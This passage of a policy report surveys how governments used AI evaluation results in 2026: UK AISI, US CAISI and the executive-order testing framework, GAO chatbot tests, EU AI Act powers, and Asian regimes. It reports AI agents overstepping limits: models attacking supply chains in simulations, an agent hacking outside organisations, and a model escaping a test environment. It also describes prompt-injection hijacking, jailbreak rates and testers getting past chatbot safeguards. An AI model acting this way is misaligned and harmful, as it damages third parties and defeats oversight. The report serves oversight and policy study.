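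This finding probably led to a quicker and more complete change in behaviour than any other AISI finding in 2026. AISI controlled the tests, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to act.

It then studied why the models had behaved as they did. In September, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that this newer model attempted similar attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), published on 23 October, recreated the original incident in simulation. The paper found that Mythos 5 often concluded, for poor reasons, that the people it was targeting were not real. The model also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers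 gave similar results.

This matters when institutes interpret their own tests, because a developer could dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model knew nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, since a model that reaches this conclusion too easily may also do so in real use. Their advice is sound, but it gives officials no estimate of how likely the behaviour is outside a test. Anthropic carried out its own analysis of the incident. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company described its model's behaviour as severe.

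In a post published with the October analysis, AISI (2026) noted that the question matters beyond testing because people increasingly give models long, unsupervised tasks. Developers do this inside their own companies too, often with newer models than the public can use. AISI addresses this problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. It argues that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model, and that several of the usual ways of managing risk have not kept up. It offers to work with developers on better practices, which could later become formal technical standards.

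The paper followed a commitment the Prime Minister made at the United Nations on 22 September, so AISI was already turning that commitment into technical proposals nearly seven weeks before its letter. But the paper stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. It also named CAISSI, AISI's US counterpart, among the bodies AISI had worked with. That partnership makes it plausible that American guidance on preparing for AI incidents draws on British guidance, but it is not evidence of this.

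### Secrecy and the lack of legal force

Critics of this arrangement complain mainly that AISI's findings are not binding and that many of them stay secret. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release testing, but point out that it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests.

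AISI has good reasons for some of this secrecy. Details of its high-risk tasks could help people misuse a model. So could working methods of bypassing a company's safeguards, at least until the company fixes the flaws they exploit.

This argument is much weaker for the names of the models. In the Frontier AI Trends Report, AISI says that some recent systems can be broken by simple, widely available methods while others withstand hours of expert work, but it does not say which are which. It explains that the report was not intended to compare specific models or developers. That comparison would be very useful to a hospital choosing between two systems, and the names would be of little help to an attacker who can already try the simple methods on every system. Leaving out names more likely helps to keep companies willing to cooperate. That matters for an institute that cannot demand access,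 but it serves AISI's relationship with developers more than the public's safety.

A possible compromise comes from software security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately, give it time to repair the flaw and then publish. AISI and the NCSC have already studied how far this practice could work for AI safeguards. If AISI waited a fixed period before naming each system, companies would have a reason to make repairs quickly. The method would not work for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

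Companies can also keep an evaluator's findings secret. At the Liaison Committee, Liam Byrne, the member of parliament who published the transcript, complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. He asked whether the companies would accept the Prime Minister's principles. Burnham replied that some people in the industry were worried and wanted governments to intervene. Byrne's transcript of the exchange includes no promise from a company.

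AISI's findings are not legally binding, but they have influenced both developers and government. Developers have repaired weaknesses that AISI found, the NCSC has changed its advice within a day, and a Prime Minister has quoted AISI to Parliament. All of them were free to ignore AISI, and so far the people most willing to act have been those who already agreed that there was a problem. The system has not yet had to deal with a developer that rejects an alarming finding and releases the model anyway.

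The government's proposed legal duties would fall mostly on the organisations that might be attacked. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets tougher rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. These organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and fines for breaking the rules would be larger. A hospital could be fined for poor defences against an AI-assisted attack, but the company that made the model could still refuse to let AISI test it.

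## From findings to government action in the United States

The UK government publishes many of AISI's findings, often with advice on how to respond. The US government publishes what its center learns about Chinese models but keeps most of what it learns about American models private. Since June 2026 it has also been setting up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber attacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that also protects the government's secret networks, has the deciding role in these tests.

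### Public reports on Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study leading Chinese models and publish the results. The center's first report, on three DeepSeek models, came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared these models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Another American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

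The report also found large differences in security. Attackers can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The hijacking result probably matters more to businesses than the jailbreak result, because a hijacked agent can harm a user who has done nothing wrong.

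CAISI also tested for political bias and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

In December 2025, CAISI published a shorter report on Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release, but CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench and V3.1 scored 36.7%, a difference of about two tasks, since the benchmark had only 15. Both models scored 40% on Cybench. Kimi K2 Thinking trailed the leading American models in hacking and software engineering, but narrowly beat them on one set of mathematics problems.

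The model's censorship depended strongly on the language. Its answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only English would have missed most of this. The model also had few users, with only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same stage.

CAISI's 1 May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much a developer's choice of tests can affect a comparison. In DeepSeek's own results, the model was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on all three sets of mathematics problems, but scored 44% on an unpublished software test, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it could not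 have picked them because V4 Pro did badly on them. On CAISI's scale of overall ability, V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, which means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task.

CAISI also found that V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. This was the opposite of its 2025 result on cost, and it did not suit the administration's message. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had presented the first report as proof that "American AI dominates". The center published the new result anyway, which is a good sign that its staff were reporting what they measured.

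### How officials used the reports

Lutnick used the DeepSeek report to warn that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Representative Darin LaHood said he hoped the report would win more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025).

Efforts to ban DeepSeek had begun well before CAISI's report. *Cassidy, Rosen Introduce Legislation to Protect Sensitive Federal Data from DeepSeek*, published by Senator Cassidy's office in May 2025, mentions several US states and allied countries that had already moved to block it on government devices. The two senators wanted to stop federal contractors from using it as well. SecurityWeek reported that other members of Congress proposed in June to ban federal use of all AI systems controlled by foreign adversaries, with exceptions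 for research and counterterrorism.

Cassidy and Rosen were mainly concerned that Chinese law requires DeepSeek to share its data with the Chinese government, a concern that would apply however safe DeepSeek's models were. CAISI's findings on hijacking gave supporters of a ban a second argument, but they did not start the campaign.

No ban or trade measure appears to cite the reports on Kimi K2 Thinking or DeepSeek V4 Pro. Businesses can still use the reports to choose a model. In a letter of 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd (2026) argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek helps developers and companies avoid unsafe Chinese products. He cited the V4 Pro report as an example of the research he wanted the center to keep publishing.

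### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. A model that passes a threshold on the classified tests becomes a "covered frontier model".

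| Decision | Who makes it | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| How the tests and the framework work | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through the Commerce Department |
| Whether a model is a covered frontier model | Director of the NSA | Not named among those consulted |
| Whether to offer a model for testing | The developer | None |
| Which partners get early access | The developer and the government together | Not specified |

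NIST, CAISI's parent, therefore has a say in designing the system but no stated role in judging a particular model. For that decision, the NSA director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. The order does not name CAISI.

The order's wording leaves some doubt about how much the NSA director decides. It first asks the agencies to "determine the threshold" for covered models and then gives "such a determination" to the director. The second phrase could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. Budd read the order as leaving the threshold to the agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as giving the director both powers.

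Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. Public release may come later still, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. For example, if a company gives its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November, the government could start testing in early September, about two months before the public launch. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

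Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or other government permission for releasing a model, so a developer can refuse to take part without breaking the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline, if the threshold covers too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets and doesn't define a covered frontier model.

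*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects the views of researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that welcomed the order. One of them, Theo Bearman, argues that the threshold should also take account of biological and chemical weapons and of AI's ability to speed up AI research. O'Brien wants the process to cover models that companies use only internally. This is a gap because the access period is counted back from a release, and a company that never releases a model to partners would have no release date.

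Other parts of the order provide ways to act on the results. Section 2 creates a clearinghouse where the government and companies coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes. It also directs CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies and, where appropriate, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models for defence. If the NSA found that a new model could break into hospital systems, the clearinghouse and CISA could respond without a new law.

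### The export controls of June 2026

The government has stronger powers outside the framework. Less than two weeks after the order, it imposed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The controls did not contradict Section 3, which limits only what that section authorises. The order leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged.

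These export controls were the most forceful US action against a model in 2026, but Transformer, a publication about AI policy, concludes that testing had little influence on them. Its article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI does seem to have tested the model days before it went offline, according to the article, and the center's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

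Transformer reports that CAISI was also peripheral to the decision to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its account relies partly on unnamed sources, and the officials involved may have used test results without saying so. Still, no published finding explains why either company had to restrict its models or what had changed when the restrictions ended.

### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. The White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day White House staff went through it with selected companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those taking part.

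Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive details of the framework. Uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and foreign governments did not know whether they could count as trusted partners. That question became urgent for the UK a few weeks later, when the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also described the plan to limit the details to a select group.

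*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests concern models' ability to carry out cyber attacks and that participation is voluntary. The order also indicates that the framework must address confidentiality, insider threats and companies' intellectual property. But the public does not know the threshold, how a company can dispute a result, or what happens when testers find something serious. The order also does not require the government to announce which models it has designated.

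The order classifies only the benchmarking process. It neither requires nor forbids publication of the framework, so keeping the framework secret is a choice. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had still not released the document by 10 September.

A nonprofit ethics group then sued for information about what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. In September the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, reached an agreement with the administration over such records. The Office of the National Cyber Director nevertheless refused to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

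### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model tests. In November an Associated Press story carried by ABC News still described the center as having "stopped publishing its research". But CAISI published assessments of Chinese models between these two stories and released draft guidance in late November.

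The apparent conflict arises mostly because short descriptions make the instruction sound broader than it was. Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report describes a pause in public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) likewise describes a halt to reports on the capabilities of leading models. The instruction is not public, so its exact scope has to be inferred from what CAISI did afterwards.

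| Type of work | Before June 2026 | After the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reports devoted to an American model | Two joint reports with the UK in late 2024, none since | None |
| Reports on Chinese models | DeepSeek (2025), Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 |
| Censorship and propaganda results | In the two 2025 reports, but not in the May 2026 report | Not in the GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 assessments |
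| Guidance on testing and safety | Several drafts and reports | Practices for handling incidents; a draft on uplift studies |
| Unpublished tests for companies and agencies | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Continuing |

The public therefore no longer gets reports devoted to American models, though these were already rare. NIST's list of the center's publications includes none after the joint test of OpenAI's o1, published in December 2024, 18 months before the instruction. The instruction mainly removed the prospect of new reports, just after CAISI had signed agreements giving it access to models from five leading developers.

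Chinese models were either exempt from the start or became exempt within weeks. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July. An exemption would make sense, because the AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish this kind of report. CAISI also has no special access to Chinese companies' secrets that it would need to protect, and anyone can download the open models and run similar tests.

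CAISI still includes some results for American models in the reports on Chinese ones, for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report named the American models, but the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI six days later did not. Readers of the joint assessment could learn how far ahead the American models were, but not which company's model was the most dangerous.

In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Department about a second omission. He was concerned that CAISI had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and he linked this to the center's lack of a permanent leader, according to *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). CAISI's full GLM-5.2 report supports the first part of his complaint, because its stated scope is capabilities, security and safeguards.

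The explanation is less convincing because the DeepSeek V4 Pro report also had no censorship results, and it appeared in May, before both the publication halt and Fall's resignation. CAISI may have dropped these tests to save time, because it no longer considered them part of its job, or for political reasons. It has not publicly said why.

The AP's statement is accurate for reports devoted to American models but too broad for the center's work as a whole. It also omits the most important point for officials, that CAISI kept testing. Agencies can still read unpublished results.

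### Leadership and independence

CAISI had three leaders in about four months of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, Transformer reports. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Burns's successor, Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*, NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting director. He still held both jobs in November.

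The AP reported on 8 November that the White House had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The center formally remains part of the Commerce Department. The report relies on two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about it. Critics told the AP that the arrangement could lead officials to alter or soften findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

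Both predictions are plausible, but the White House already had a great deal of control. It had removed a director and stopped a series of publications before anyone reported an informal arrangement. The larger problem is that Congress has not written the center's duties into law, so the administration can change them without asking Congress. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a test result, but outsiders would find this hard to detect because the results most likely to cause political trouble are no longer published.

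Members of both parties have questioned these changes. Budd, a Republican, supported giving the NSA a role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna, a Democrat, wrote a letter quoting CAISI's July assessment that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyber attacks, and added that the same model escaped from a testing environment in August (Khanna, 2026). He could make this argument because CAISI had published the finding, but members of Congress cannot publicly cite classified results on American models.

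Congress has also considered making the center permanent. MeriTalk reports that Representative Jay Obernolte planned to do so through the Great American AI Act. The draft would authorise $100 million for the center, but it had little chance of passing in 2026 because it would also override state AI laws. A second bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center's current work into law, allow it up to $20 million and order a study of whether it should leave NIST. Transformer puts the center's 2026 funding at about $15 million, counting its $10 million yearly budget and a $10 million government loan spread over two years.

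A permanent legal basis would make it harder for a president to close the center or change its duties. It would not by itself require anyone to act on the center's findings or allow staff to publish them. To allow publication, Congress would have to require it by law, with an exception for sensitive details.

### The Government Accountability Office's chatbot tests

Congress can also commission its own tests. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) investigates federal programmes for Congress and does not answer to the president. On 18 November 2026 it published the results of secret tests of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Senator Maggie Hassan had asked the GAO to examine how people could misuse commercial AI tools.

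In spring 2026, GAO staff posed as ordinary users and asked four chatbots for help planning attacks, running one test on each. All four chatbots refused some requests, removed information or suspended the account, but staff got past the safeguards each time. They had a plan in less than 12 hours, and outside experts judged the plans workable. To prevent misuse, GAO left out the prompts and technical details. It also did not reveal which chatbot produced which plan.

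The companies did not know about the GAO's tests in advance, whereas CAISI depends on agreements with developers and often tests versions of a model with fewer safeguards. The GAO tested what a customer could get, including any filters and account bans, so its results are good evidence that the safeguards on four widely used products could fail in the spring of 2026.

Four tests cannot show how often the safeguards fail or which company's are best. Anthropic objected to the comparison between models. One company pointed out that, of more than 300 prompts, about a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third got safer alternatives. A GAO official replied that the staff had still obtained the information they wanted. His argument is stronger if the question is whether a determined user can succeed, but the company's figures would be more useful for estimating how much harmful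 material a casual user sees.

The tests also had no comparison group using only a search engine, so the report does not show how much AI added to the danger. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

Hassan, who is expected to lead the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, responded that Congress must act. The tests have not yet led to a law, but they have given her evidence that she can quote in public and that the White House could not withhold.

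### The case for and against secret testing

Some secrecy is necessary to keep useful details from attackers and test tasks out of training data. If companies knew the exact threshold for a covered frontier model, they might also train a model to score just below it. Developers are more likely to hand over an unreleased model if the government promises to protect their trade secrets, so the order builds confidentiality into the access framework.

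Classified testing also gives results to agencies that can use them. The NSA knows how foreign governments attack American networks and can design more realistic tests than a civilian agency working from public information. CISA can order other civilian agencies to fix a weakness. Budd similarly argues for combining the NSA's expertise with CAISI's. The two were already linked through the TRAINS taskforce, which the US AI Safety Institute set up to test national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from the NSA and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security as members, and says that the taskforce continued to expand under CAISI.

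This argument assumes that the agencies have the staff and the authority to act. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubts that this is true of CISA, which has lost a third of its staff and has had no Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. Transformer's account of the export controls raises a different doubt, because senior officials had access to technical evidence but seem to have decided mainly on other grounds. Officials may have to explain why they ignored a finding, but only if it is public.

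The Federation of American Scientists is most concerned about mistakes. If the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, no outside expert can catch an error. With a public benchmark, evaluators can at least compare scores. CAISI notes, for example, that its results on one software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, agent software and token limits. Nobody outside the government can compare scores on a classified test, and an unnoticed fault in one could lead the government to clear a dangerous model or hold back a harmless one.

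The federation proposes that independent, government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, review the classified tests. These centers already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The review would take some time, and the government has at most 30 days with a model. The centers could avoid much of the delay by checking the test itself before any model arrives and reviewing only a sample of results afterwards. Bearman suggests going further and giving other qualified evaluators access to the models, because the government may not be able to keep up with new ones.

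The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework's rules than for the tests. Publishing how long a review takes, how a company can challenge a designation or how the government chooses trusted partners would not help anyone attack a computer. The federation wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A hospital could then check whether it qualifies for early access to a model that might help it fix its systems before attackers have a similar one.

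## Evaluation results under EU law and in other countries

Developers can refuse to have their models tested in the UK and the US, but the EU's AI Act requires them to test their most capable models, report the results and give the AI Office's own testers access to the models on request. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act against makers of general-purpose models, and it has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

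### What developers must test and report

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate such a model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

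Article 55 does not specify which tests to run. The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025. Most of the relevant developers have signed it, according to the Commission, although Meta refused. A company that has not signed has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

Signatories of the Code must assess at least four risks: cyber attacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the Code, they should give evaluators enough computing power and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The Code gives 20 working days as an example of a suitable testing period, which is more than institutes have often had before a release.

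As well as running their own tests, signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk. There are two exceptions. The first covers a model that is at least as safe as another that has already gone through the full process. The second covers a company that searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call, and found nobody suitable. That company can go ahead but must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception could matter a great deal, because few organisations can test for biological or cyber risks and the company chooses which ones to approach.

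The company sends the results to the AI Office in a Model Report. It has to explain why it considers the risks acceptable, attach any reports from external evaluators, and include at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The examples let the AI Office see how the model responded to specific inputs, which a score alone does not show.

The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the EU market. In some cases the company may send a short version first and the rest up to 15 working days later. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so an alarming result could reach the office on the day the public gets the model.

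The Code also covers who inside the company must act on a result. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Developers must also give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

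### When the AI Office can test a model itself

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office may evaluate a model on two grounds. It may check whether a developer is obeying the law, if the information the Office has requested is insufficient. It may also investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

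An evaluation by the AI Office has a legal effect that an institute's findings lack. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". A worrying result from AISI or a university would not be enough by itself, but it could lead the Scientific Panel to raise an alert and the AI Office to run its own evaluation.

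| Power | Main condition | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Needed to check compliance | First formal requests on 24 August |
| Evaluate a model or appoint experts to do it | Information is insufficient, or a systemic risk needs investigating | None |
| Require the developer to reduce a risk | An evaluation raised serious concern | None |
| Have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Necessary and appropriate | None |
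| Fine a developer up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | Breach of the rules, including refusing access | None |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access rules. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it. It can demand every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do, which AISI has had to ask companies to do voluntarily.

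The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, had argued for writing such detailed forms of access into the regulation. It considers them necessary for detecting the systemic risks the Act addresses. This view is consistent with AISI's experience of testing OpenAI's safeguards.

When the Commission hires outside experts, it must consider whether they had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. The rule protects against testers who depend on the industry for income. The regulation does not bar experts who had such contracts. A ban would exclude some of the people best able to do the work, because many of the most experienced testers have worked for developers.

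When there is initial evidence of a breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. Of the institutes and regulators discussed so far, the Commission comes closest to having a public power to block a release on safety grounds, but these measures are exceptional.

The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027, and its rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. But models put on the EU market before August 2025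 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which it discusses a developer's tests and safeguards without using its formal powers. The Commission calls these talks its "first tool of choice" and says they will continue, and perhaps intensify, now that it can enforce the rules.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators,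 and what they do with outside safety recommendations.

Some developers did not get these questions because they had already been in close contact with the Commission for months, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. This suggests that the formal powers also encourage informal cooperation, since a company that answers fully in talks may avoid a legal demand. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and faces a fine if it still does not reply.

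*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. According to a summary of Euronews' account in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen has confirmed that the Office sent requests but has not named the companies.

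This is the closest thing so far to an evaluation result leading to a formal step under the AI Act. But the step was prompted by what the agents did to other people's computers during tests, and benchmark and cyber range scores do not appear to have played a part. The Commission has not announced running its own model evaluation, ordering a developer to change a model, or fining a developer under these rules.

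The investigation may also show the limits of the law. Lawyers have argued that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and it is unclear whether an agent's accidental escape onto the real internet would count. The exemption would be a weaker defence if the model was already on the market during the test.

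Applying the exemption would be strange, because a developer would have to report what its model did in a successful test, but the regulator might have no power over a test that harmed a third party.

The AI Office also has limited resources. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while AISI has more than 100 technical staff and no enforcement duties. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

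Political pressure may be a greater obstacle. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that President Trump warned the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law. Most developers the AI Office might fine are American. Several organisations have urged the Office in an open letter to use its powers early. One of the organisers, Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI, expects the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

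### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also requires developers to assess risks. Companies whose models pass a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system for dealing with safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a breach.

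The Korean threshold is 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's. When the law took effect, the ministry knew of no model that met its criteria, so the duty may have had little effect at first. A high threshold spares smaller companies the paperwork, but it can miss a dangerous model trained efficiently. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, the order to correct a breach would matter far more than the fine.

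No published case was found in which a safety assessment under the AI Basic Act led to an order. The clearest Korean example of officials acting on a technical examination is an earlier privacy case. In February 2025 South Korea's data protection commission examined DeepSeek's app and found shortcomings in how it handled personal data. On the commission's recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in the country, then resumed them in April. This finding was much easier to act on than an estimate of what a model might do if misused, because the commission already had legal powers and could point to a specific fault.

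Singapore relies on guidance. In 2025, its assurance pilot paired 16 testing firms with 17 organisations using AI in real products. The testers found that ready-made test data rarely suited a particular product, and that they could miss where a fault arose if they checked only the final answer. They also advised caution in using one language model to mark another's answers.

The government agency IMDA used these lessons in a draft "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models. The kit covers made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks, and resistance to malicious prompts. A company tests its whole product, including the documents the product searches and the filters around the model. A bank's chatbot, for example, might use a safe model and still reveal one customer's details to another if someone connected it to the wrong database.

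Experience from one set of tests shaped the instructions for later ones, which is a documented use of evaluation results. But companies use the kit voluntarily, and a company that finds a serious fault in its product does not have to report it to IMDA.

### Japan, India, Canada and Australia

| Country | Legal position | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | The 2025 AI Promotion Act has no fines | The institute turned its guide to safety evaluation into free testing software |
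| India | Official guidelines of November 2025 rely mainly on existing laws | None found |
| Canada | The proposed AI law lapsed in January 2025 | None found beyond work on shared testing methods |
| Australia | No general AI law | None found for a model test; a security assessment led to a ban on DeepSeek on government devices |

Japan's guide lists ten subjects for testers to consider, including whether outsiders can verify a system. The guide creates no legal duty, but it has had a practical effect because developers can use the software to run tests on these subjects.

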